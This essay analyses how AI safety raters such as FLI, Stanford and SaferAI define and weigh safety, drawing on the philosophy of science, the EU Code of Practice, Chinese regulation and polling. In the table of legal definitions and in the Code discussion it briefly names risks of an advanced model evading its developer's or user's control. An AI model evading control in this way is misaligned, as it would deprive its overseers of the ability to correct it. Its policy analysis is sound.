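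This doesn't mean that the raters should all adopt one standard. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research on better ones. They also found that, despite their disagreements, the ratings carry some information, especially about how ESG scores relate to stock returns.

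### Why do the leaders stay the same?

One possible explanation is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more care. Stanford's findings lend this some support. Only four of the 13 companies it assessed, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested their model's risks before release and published the results at the time. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. A company can't publish such evidence without doing the work, unless it invents the results. Greater care explains Google's place less well, because Google earned neither of those points.

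Another explanation is that the leaders are better at producing the documents both raters rely on. In both December 2025 and July 2026, FLI's top five were the five companies that answered its survey. But Anthropic led the seven shared companies in Stanford's index without preparing its own report, although its staff discussed the scores extensively with the Stanford team. The leaders also did not do well on computing power and training data, as they should have if they were good at documenting everything. They seem to document safety in particular, perhaps because they do more of it or because regulators and raters ask about it.

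The raters also share some sources. FLI's use of material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch could help explain why Anthropic leads all three ratings. Shared sources explain much less of the agreement between FLI and Stanford. FLI uses two of Stanford's model benchmarks, but the Transparency Index doesn't score companies on results from those benchmarks.

The grades from FLI's own panel could also share a subtler influence, which is each reviewer's overall impression of a company. Berg and colleagues found that an ESG rater's overall view of a firm influenced how it scored the firm on specific subjects. Similarly, an FLI reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as a careful company might grade it higher on current harms as well as on risk assessment. Re-averaging the grades would then make the definition of safety look less important than it is.

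FLI's reviewers don't grade on reputation alone. In December 2025 they gave xAI a C for information sharing and an F for current harms. In 2026 they gave Alibaba a better grade than Meta for current harms, and one reviewer called Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger than expected". But FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers who liked a company in one domain also tended to favour it in others. FLI could reduce this risk by having different people grade each domain, or by hiding company names where the evidence allows it, as with benchmark results.

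## When does a value-laden rating become advocacy?

Below the top three companies, the order depends on what a rater means by safety, and evidence alone can't settle what the word should mean. Critics often treat this as a defect, assuming that a rating would be more trustworthy if nobody's values had influenced it.

Philosophers call this standard the value-free ideal. It allows moral and political values to help decide what scientists study, which experiments are too cruel to run and what people do with the results, but not to influence what scientists conclude from the evidence. Many philosophers of science now reject the ideal, and two of their arguments apply to the word "safe".

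### Why "safe" can't be purely factual

Psychologists report that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning one about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Researchers can simply time a commute, but before measuring well-being they have to decide what it means for a life to go well. Some count pleasant and unpleasant emotions, some ask people how satisfied they are, and others look for competence and a sense of meaning. Each choice rules out certain findings. A researcher who counts only emotions can't find that a tormented artist is doing well, even if the artist values that life greatly.

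The claim that one AI company is safer than another combines facts with value judgments. Tests can measure how often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but calling the model safe also requires judging that the remaining risk is acceptable. Comparing companies requires a further judgment, because no test shows how many leaked conversations are as bad as a missing plan for controlling a powerful system.

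The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to report how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. Raters could do this with conditional claims, which people can accept even if they disagree about safety. For example, FLI's July 2026 grades support the claim that Meta is ahead of Alibaba if safety means readiness for catastrophe, but behind if it means avoiding present harms.

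Alexandrova doubts that this gets rid of the values. Someone still has to choose which definitions to test, and there are far more than three. Some traditions, for example, hold that well-being is knowledge of God. Value judgments also come up throughout the research. Researchers who see divorce only as a loss will study the shock just after it, while those who see it as a transformation will follow people for years. She adds that scientists learn about values from facts. For example, the effects of orphanages on children persuaded psychologists that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being.

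The number of possible definitions is a smaller problem for AI raters, who could report results for the few definitions that people dispute. But raters have to keep making value judgments. For instance, when FLI added its indicator on safety incidents, it had to decide whether to count harms that a company's AI had only allegedly caused, and it chose to count them.

### How much evidence is enough?

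Values also affect how sure a rater should be before giving a verdict. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) builds on the idea of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. She argues that if being wrong would hurt people, scientists have to consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

Her main example is dioxin, a toxic chemical. In one much-debated study, researchers gave groups of 50 female rats different daily doses. Cancer clearly increased at the two higher doses but not at the lowest. This might mean that low doses are harmless, but the groups were too small to detect a rise of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. People may get cancer if scientists wrongly assume a safe threshold, and regulation will be stricter than necessary if they wrongly assume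 there isn't one. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those in countries that didn't, such as the United States.

Two raters could agree about every fact and still give a company different verdicts if they weigh the harms of a wrong verdict differently. Suppose a rater thinks a company is safe with probability p, that wrongly calling it safe would do harm a, and that wrongly calling it unsafe would do harm b. Calling the company safe does less expected harm when (1 − p) × a < p × b, or equivalently when p > a ÷ (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, p must be above 50%. If wrongly calling the company safe is nine times worse, p must be above 90%. Someone who fears extinction will assign a very large value to a, while an accelerationist who thinks delay causes deaths will assign a higher value to b.

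Raters have to make a value judgment whenever a company discloses nothing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F, which is reasonable if false reassurance is a worse mistake than unfairness to a company. A reader who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad might prefer no grade.

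Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to count as evidence themselves. By the same rule, a rater may demand strong proof from a company but may not fail it because a bad grade would help a campaign.

### Should raters leave the weighing to readers?

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists should leave value judgments to the people who use their results. On this view, a rater would report what each company does and let customers, investors and lawmakers decide what matters. Stanford's Transparency Index comes fairly close to doing this.

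Douglas replies that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes. Scientists also make risky choices that nobody else sees. In the dioxin study, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths in the rats' livers were cancer, and the slides were evaluated three separate times. A regulator who saw only one final count couldn't have reconsidered those decisions.

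The value-free ideal still has defenders. According to *Inductive Risk*, letting values govern how scientists handle uncertainty would probably weaken the justification for their conclusions. That worry makes sense for ratings, since a reader who doesn't share the rater's fears has less reason to accept the grade. In *Measuring the Machine*, a thesis on testing generative AI models, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should describe what a system does and disclose their own assumptions. She prefers a spread of results to a single verdict.

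An AI rater can leave the weighing to readers more easily than a pathologist can, because most of the evidence is documents the rater can publish. FLI publishes the evidence it gives its reviewers. But few people will read more than a hundred pages before choosing a chatbot, so a summary grade is useful too. A rater can offer both, as long as readers can trace the grade back to the evidence.

### Five questions for a rating

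If nobody can rate safety without values, something other than their presence must turn a rating into advocacy. Alexandrova identifies two more specific faults. Imposition means building in a view of well-being that the people under study have good reasons to reject. Inattention means failing to notice that one has made a value judgment. Her example of inattention is a British Treasury economist who insisted that evaluation simply means cost-benefit analysis.

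The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to combining several measures into one score. It accepts that weights are value judgments and warns that people can misuse a composite score to support a policy they already favour, particularly if its construction isn't transparent. Its remedies include explaining the framework, checking how much the results change under different weights, and letting readers break the score down into its component measures.

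A further condition comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Alexandrova cites. Anyone testing a hypothesis has to give the evidence a fair chance of counting against it. Together, these ideas suggest five questions:

1. Does the rater state its values?
2. Could someone who rejects those values still use the component scores?
3. Could other people repeat the scoring and get similar results?
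4. Could the evidence produce a result that the rater would dislike?
5. Does each indicator measure what a company does, or whether it agrees with the rater?

A rater that doesn't explain its values or publish its scoring may just be careless. The charge of advocacy is much stronger when evidence couldn't realistically change the result, or when a company can raise its grade by taking the rater's side. FLI's hardest cases are its three indicators on companies' opinions and politics.

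### Endorsing FLI's own statement

One of those indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The statement says the prohibition should not be lifted before there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in."

The Future of Life Institute's own pages show that the statement is its project. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release that FLI's website dates to March 2026, Hardin (2026) wrote that FLI had "launched" the initiative. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an FLI newsletter, calls the statement "our Statement on Superintelligence" and asks readers to sign.

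FLI was less open about this in the definition it gave its reviewers, which describes an open letter supported by a broad coalition and doesn't mention FLI's role. A few pages later, an entry about Z.ai in the evidence for a different indicator does call the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

The Future of Life Institute defends the indicator by saying that endorsement publicly commits people and organisations to restraint. This defence has some merit. A chief executive who signs is asking for a rule that would bind their own company, and could face embarrassment for later opposing one.

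But signing the statement doesn't commit a company to anything. Signers call for a prohibition, and they can keep developing AI until a government imposes one. Z.ai's chief executive signed, yet the company has not published a safety framework. FLI's evidence also includes signatures from six employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, although these reveal little about what their employers will do.

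Stuart Russell, one of FLI's seven reviewers, also signed the statement. FLI says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and support for a cause isn't a financial conflict. FLI doesn't say who graded which domain, but if Russell graded this one, he was judging companies partly on whether they agreed with him.

The clearest case of advocacy among FLI's 37 indicators is the one that measures agreement with a text FLI is promoting. Evidence about a company's safety practices can't change the result. FLI would lose little by dropping this indicator, because its indicators on safety frameworks already cover whether a company has committed to stopping.

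### Warning the public about extreme risks

Another indicator covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they discuss this often, specifically and with evidence. The Future of Life Institute has a good reason for asking, because developers know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and which warning signs have appeared. Hiding that knowledge would be wrong even if the danger turned out to be small, just as it is wrong for a drug company to hide side effects.

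However, FLI excludes technical safety papers, safety frameworks and model cards (the reports that accompany new models) from this indicator because it covers them elsewhere. That leaves mostly speeches, interviews, blog posts and signed statements. For Anthropic, the evidence includes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and for Google DeepMind, it includes a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the biggest risk could be missing out. These opinions about the future don't show whether either company is hiding anything.

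A company also loses points on this indicator if it concludes that the danger is small, however good its reasons. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, for example, has argued that the debate about existential risk is ill defined and has little scientific evidence behind it.

Some of FLI's evidence again involves a member of its panel, David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. FLI lists which leaders signed it. Still, dramatic warnings alone don't seem to raise grades much. Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and xAI got a D for information sharing.

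FLI could keep what is valuable here by asking whether a company promptly discloses dangerous test results and whether its leaders' public claims match those results. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe could accept that standard, and it would count against leaders who exaggerate the danger as well as those who play it down.

### Taking sides on legislation

FLI's indicator on safety legislation is the one it can best defend, because lobbying is part of a company's conduct. A company that helps defeat a law on safety testing affects how every developer behaves, and that effect could matter more than anything in the company's own safety framework.

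According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz co-founded Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and whose targets include rules on liability and on safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety, SB 315, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

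The problem lies in the scale FLI gives its reviewers, which includes advocating for stronger safety standards, both in public and to lawmakers, in its description of an A for information sharing. The description of a C includes "mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation", and that of a D includes messages that discourage stronger oversight. A company that stayed out of politics would therefore fit the description of a C on this point, and one that opposed a badly written bill for good reasons might do worse. Anthropic and Brockman both support groups that try to influence elections, and they differ on FLI's scale because of the side they chose.

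The reviewers don't seem to have followed the scale strictly. Google DeepMind got a B- for information sharing even though Google or its trade groups had opposed several safety bills. FLI advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. That advice suggests a fairer standard, since even someone who opposes most AI regulation can agree that a company shouldn't promise the public one thing and lobby for the opposite.

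Readers who object to these three indicators can't remove them alone, because FLI publishes only one grade for all ten information-sharing indicators. They can leave out the whole domain, but that barely changes the order of the companies. So although the three indicators are a fault in the index, they don't explain which company ranks first or last.

### The dispute over *Doing Business*

The World Bank faced a similar dispute over *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The ranking's labour indicator generally gave countries better scores if their laws put fewer limits on hiring, working hours and dismissal. Trade unions objected that this treated worker protection only as a cost. In 2009 the Bank told its staff not to base policy advice on the indicator, and from the 2011 edition it left labour out of the ranking but kept publishing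 the data.

The Bank's labour indicator recorded real laws, so it measured conduct. But the Bank scored one side of a political dispute as correct, as FLI does on regulation. FLI could adopt the Bank's solution by publishing each company's lobbying record without grading it.

*Doing Business* ended in 2021 after irregularities were found in its data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The altered data were a more serious failure than the labour indicator, because readers had no way to spot them and so couldn't allow for them as they could for a known bias.

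### The same questions for other ratings

The same five questions give better results for FLI's Current Harms domain and for SaferAI's ratings:

| Question | FLI's three disputed indicators | FLI's Current Harms domain | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the values clear? | Mostly, but not FLI's part in the statement | Partly | Yes |
| Can people who reject them use the parts? | Only by leaving out the whole domain | They can use the benchmark scores | Yes, all 65 criteria |
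| Can others repeat the scoring? | They can check the facts but not the grades | They can check the benchmarks but not the grades | Partly |
| Could the rater dislike the result? | Hardly, on endorsement | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct or agreement? | Often agreement | Mostly conduct | Conduct on paper, and some agreement about method |

To its credit, the Current Harms domain can produce unwelcome results, since reviewers criticised even top-ranked Anthropic for its military work. The domain's main dispute over values is about such work, which some people see as a harm and others as a duty to defend democracies. The Future of Life Institute doesn't settle that dispute for its reviewers, but it does ask what a company supplies to armed forces and under what safeguards. The bigger weakness is that reviewers keep their weights private.

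Ratings of present harms can also reward agreement with the rater. Where people dispute the ADL's definition of antisemitism, the ADL's score partly measures whether a chatbot agrees with the ADL. FLI's indicator on extreme risks has the same kind of problem.

SaferAI does best on openness. For each score, Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning, the quotation behind it, and a suggested improvement. Many of their findings are useful even to people who don't worry about extinction. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role like that of an executive risk officer in any detail. The scoring is harder to repeat, because it takes judgment and some of SaferAI's earlier scores changed without an obvious cause.

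SaferAI asks each company to state its own limit on acceptable risk, the most contested value. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to question. Every company scored below 25% on this part of the assessment. However, SaferAI does insist on its preferred method, which uses probabilities, so a company that considers them meaningless will lose points for saying so.

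Stelling and colleagues also expect campaigners to use their findings to argue for regulation. That doesn't make the scores advocacy, because campaigners can use accurate measurements too. SaferAI's help with G42's framework is a better reason for suspicion, but the framework scored only 24%, so the rater doesn't seem to have favored its own work.

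## Whose values set the criteria?

Raters currently take the values behind their criteria mostly from their own staff, from experts whom the staff invite, and from official texts such as laws and codes of practice.

### Two groups of experts

Seven people graded companies for FLI in 2026. Five others sit on the advisory board of Stanford's Transparency Index. This table draws mainly on the biographies that the Future of Life Institute and Stanford CRFM publish:

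| Person | Role | Field | Known work or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Trager | FLI reviewer | International governance | Advises governments and companies on technology regulation |
| Tegan Maharaj | FLI reviewer | Machine learning | Studies ecological risk and responsible AI |
| Sharon Li | FLI reviewer | Computer science | Works on the reliability of AI in open-ended settings |
| Sneha Revanur | FLI reviewer | Advocacy | Founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation |
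| Yi Zeng | FLI reviewer | AI | Heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; serves on UN and UNESCO expert groups |
| Stuart Russell | FLI reviewer | Computer science | Signed the call to prohibit superintelligence |
| David Krueger | FLI reviewer | Machine learning | Initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Arvind Narayanan | Stanford board | Computer science | Co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning |
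| Daniel Ho | Stanford board | Law, political science | Works on administrative and antidiscrimination law |
| Danielle Allen | Stanford board | Political philosophy | Campaigns for democratic reform |
| Daron Acemoglu | Stanford board | Economics | Studies political economy, growth and innovation |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Stanford board | AI ethics | Led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning |

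FLI's panel consists mostly of computer scientists, and its biographies mention no lawyer or economist. Stanford's board covers law, economics and philosophy, but nobody on it has made extinction or loss of control a main subject. Narayanan and index author Sayash Kapoor have argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

The reviewers' biographies aren't enough to tell whether one group will give more weight to catastrophic risk and the other to fairness. Revanur's group also works on algorithmic bias, and Zeng's UNESCO group dealt with AI ethics. Outsiders would need to see the individual grades to check whether a reviewer's background affected them.

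FLI's staff and reviewers also have different jobs. The staff choose the companies and indicators, write the grading scales and set the weight of each domain before the reviewers grade the companies. Reviewers can comment on the method, but only after FLI has settled it for that edition.

Stanford's board is involved earlier and advises on how to measure transparency, calculate and present the scores, and explain the findings to companies and the public. It doesn't grade the companies. Wan and colleagues wrote the 2025 indicators, and the board and other AI researchers reviewed them.

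If FLI's graders and Stanford's advisers swapped places, Acemoglu and Allen would grade companies on FLI's 37 indicators, and present harms would still make up a sixth of the total. Russell and Krueger would advise Stanford on what to ask, and could argue for more indicators on loss of control. The people who choose the questions therefore have more influence over what "safety" means than the people who grade the answers. At FLI, the people who choose the questions are mostly staff whose names and views attract much less attention than the panel's.

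### How official texts define the danger

Raters who borrow from official texts seem to make fewer of these choices themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives companies credit for signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. In 2026 it also showed its reviewers which parts of the EU Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 relate to each domain, and told them to use these as context, not as a scoring guide. The scoring guide still uses some of the same vocabulary. To get an A for its safety framework, a company needs "clear systemic-risk identification", and "systemic risk" is the EU's term.

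The texts define the danger in different ways:

| Text | What it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk": a single incident in which an advanced model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
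| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | "Critical harm" from such weapons, or from an AI model that commits what would be a crime if a person did it | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk": a risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities that can spread widely and affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | No number of victims, but the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
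| Seoul commitments | "Severe risks" | Each company sets its own |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law, so the New York threshold in the table comes from an earlier version of the law and is not a current rule.

An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but not under xAI's, which requires more than a hundred deaths. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, California's definition wouldn't cover them, because it requires a single incident of a listed kind. It also wouldn't cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million people. The EU's definition might cover the tool, because it includes fundamental rights, and that possibility led to a long dispute.

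### Should the EU Code have required companies to assess discrimination?

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to the Code, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

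Their first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. In its comments on that draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, objected to the qualifier "large-scale" and asked the drafters to be more explicit about how they weighed a threat's probability against its severity.

In their second draft, the drafters instead moved fundamental rights to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. They weakened the wording again in the third draft, in March 2025. Tech Policy Press pointed out that by then the optional list also included major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material and harm to the environment.

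The drafters had three main reasons:

- The Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too.
- They thought that other laws, such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules, dealt with these harms better.
- A general-purpose model has many uses that its developer doesn't know about. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that the drafters therefore wanted to hold the businesses that build products on a model responsible when those products infringe human rights.

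CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answers all three. The Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) give discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT also cites research in which larger language models were better at processing African American English but more biased against its speakers. If that is right, at least one kind of discrimination increases with capability, so it could pass the drafters' test. Other biases may shrink as models improve.

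CDT's reply about other laws is more persuasive because it identifies specific gaps. The strictest duties for online platforms apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act requires only public authorities and some private organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. A business that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may know too little about the training data to find the cause of a bias.

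Several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also told the Commission that they had never meant these risks to be voluntary.

The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, is a compromise. Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model could pose. The Code's examples include discrimination, privacy violations, and damage to mental health or the environment. The company then decides which of these are systemic, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

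A company has to define measurable levels of danger for the four named risks, but it may use other criteria for the rest if such levels don't fit. It has to consider discrimination, but it can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk and do nothing more about it under this part of the Code.

Torchio and Goodger call the final Code an acceptable compromise but want future versions to add discrimination to its list of risks. They thank experts from FLI for contributing to their brief. This is some evidence against the idea that FLI has no interest in discrimination, though it doesn't show that those experts agreed with every recommendation.

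### Does borrowing from law make a rating legitimate?

The AI Act has a legitimacy that no nonprofit can claim, because elected politicians debated and passed it. The Code has less of that legitimacy. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. Companies opposed strict rules on risk and copyright and repeatedly said they might not sign. American officials also put pressure on the Commission. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told the privacy association IAPP that the final Code had important provisions on fundamental rights but that companies had "obtained important concessions".

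A rater who copies the Code's four compulsory risks adopts the result of that bargaining. SaferAI's list of main risks has the same four, whether or not SaferAI took them from the Code. The overlap makes the list look less eccentric, but it only weakly supports leaving out discrimination. The drafters argued mainly that discrimination belonged under other laws or fell outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is different from arguing that it matters less. Someone rating a company's overall safety can't rely on either reason.

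Raters also choose some criteria themselves. The final Code dropped the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had contained, yet three of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. FLI also says that it chose to highlight existential risk strategy even though leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Both decisions may be good, but FLI can't justify them by pointing to the law.

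Another problem is that both the EU Code and SB 53 rely on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Companies had already promised such frameworks in Seoul, but kept the right to set their own thresholds. If a rater takes its criteria from the law, some of those criteria may reflect what companies were already willing to do. SaferAI reduces this problem by taking its standards from other industries.

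Official texts are most useful to a rater as evidence of what a company has agreed to. A company that signed the Code and then broke it has failed to meet a standard it accepted. The texts are much less useful for deciding which harms to leave out.

### Chinese companies and "complete passivity"

Legal standards also vary from country to country, which makes it hard to rate Chinese and American companies on the same scale. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. According to the guide, Chinese companies must register algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments before releasing some services, and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores, and prison. Regulators also use officially voluntary standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

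FLI warns reviewers that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because they aren't expected to. In the United States, until recently, companies mostly wrote their own safety rules, and outsiders judged them by what they had promised. In China, the state writes most of the rules and companies are responsible for following them. A company that obeys the regulator and publishes little could therefore be negligent by the American standard but responsible by the Chinese one.

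One of FLI's reviewers rejected the second standard for existential safety, calling full deference to government guidance "complete passivity." FLI gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai identical advice that repeated the phrase.

The criticism is reasonable for existential safety. According to FLI's guide, China has no binding law, technical standard or even draft rule on it, only speeches and policy guidance. A 2025 national framework calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, but it doesn't specify how companies should do so. If a company waits for instructions, nobody is working out how to prevent such a loss of control.

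The criticism is less fair to Z.ai than to the other two. Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published it. FLI can't give much credit for a plan that nobody outside the company has seen, but having an unpublished plan isn't the same as being passive.

The criticism would also be weaker in domains where China has binding rules. Reviewers seem to have taken those rules into account, since FLI says the three companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment and not their own leadership on safety. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, their best grade in any domain.

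Public evidence doesn't show how much testing Chinese companies do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the time of release. Companies may have tested others privately. A company that sends an assessment to its regulator but doesn't publish it would look the same in these figures as one that did no testing.

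DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* points out that the Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so a Chinese "safety" rule may be about national security or controlling information. But concern about catastrophic risk is not purely Western. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, appear genuinely concerned about it.

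A fairer scorecard could report separately whether each company obeys the rules where it is based and what it does beyond them. FLI already collects much of the evidence for this.

### What does the public worry about?

Raters could also ask the public which harms matter most. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,446 American adults about a series of possible worries and found that 77% were concerned that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% that it would put "too many people out of work permanently", and 61% about how much electricity it needs.

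In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked that group to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Pollsters get different priorities depending on whether they suggest the worries or let people name them. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which also included British participants, found more concern about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

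The scorecards match these worries only in places:

- **Political chaos.** SaferAI expects companies to plan for manipulation, and it is one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks.
- **Electricity.** Stanford's index asks about energy use, while FLI lists environmental costs among the harms it misses.
- **Jobs.** None of FLI's 37 indicators is specifically about unemployment. The subject comes up only in the guidance on existential safety strategy, which asks how a company would share AI's benefits if it caused mass unemployment.
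- **Human skills.** FLI says that its index misses the loss of users' cognitive independence.

This doesn't prove that the raters have the wrong priorities. Some of the public's worries, most clearly unemployment, are hard to blame on one company. People may also know little about a risk that experts have studied for years. And people who are asked how worried they are don't have to choose between risks, so someone could worry about jobs and still want a rating to give more weight to extinction.

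A better survey for this purpose would have people divide 100 points among FLI's six domains. It would also need participants outside the United States and Britain, since three of the nine companies FLI rates are Chinese and one is French.

### Who else could choose?

Expert panels are good at deciding whether a test for dangerous capabilities was rigorous. But technical knowledge can't determine how many points privacy should get compared with loss of control, and the rater can influence the answer by choosing which experts to invite.

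Legislatures have a better claim to make that choice, but they are slow, and each has authority only within its own country. A rater who used the law as a standard would also have to decide which laws count. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a rater who deferred to every country's laws would have to reward censorship that Ranking Digital Rights would mark down.

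A rater could instead consult the people whom AI affects, such as data workers, rejected job applicants or families suing over a suicide. The European Commission already suggests interviews with ordinary people and community consultations as ways for companies to study a risk, and the Seoul commitments include explaining whether the public has any part in assessing a company's models. FLI has no separate indicator for consultation. Consultation would probably improve the indicators on present harms more than anything else suggested here. Its main drawback is that people can organise around harms they have suffered, while nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe from AI. A rater who listened only to organised groups could therefore neglect the risk of a catastrophe, which would affect everyone.

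Citizen panels avoid that bias by choosing members at random, giving them time to hear evidence and asking for a joint recommendation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, considered abortion in this way before the country's 2018 referendum. A similar panel could set the weights for a scorecard. But its members would depend heavily on whoever chose the speakers and wrote the briefings, so the organisers' values could still influence the weights. The organisers could reduce this influence by letting accelerationists, people worried about extinction and critics from AI ethics each choose some of the speakers.

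A simpler option is to publish the domain grades with no total, so that nobody has to weigh one domain against another. But journalists would probably work out an average anyway, and companies could advertise whichever grade suited them. Someone would also still have to choose the domains. FLI, for example, gives a separate grade to existential safety but not to discrimination.

Letting readers of a rating set the weights would make the value judgment visible and leave it to them. Most readers would probably keep the default weights, so the rater's choice would still matter. Readers also can't give weight to something nobody measured, such as how a company's customers use its models in hiring.

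A rater could combine these methods, since they suit different parts of the work. Affected people could help choose the indicators, experts could grade them, and a citizen panel could set default weights that readers were free to change. That would cost far more than FLI's present arrangement, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford it for an index that comes out twice a year. FLI could start by publishing numeric scores for its six domains alongside the letter grades. Anyone who disagreed with its weights could then calculate their own total without guessing what number a C+ represents.
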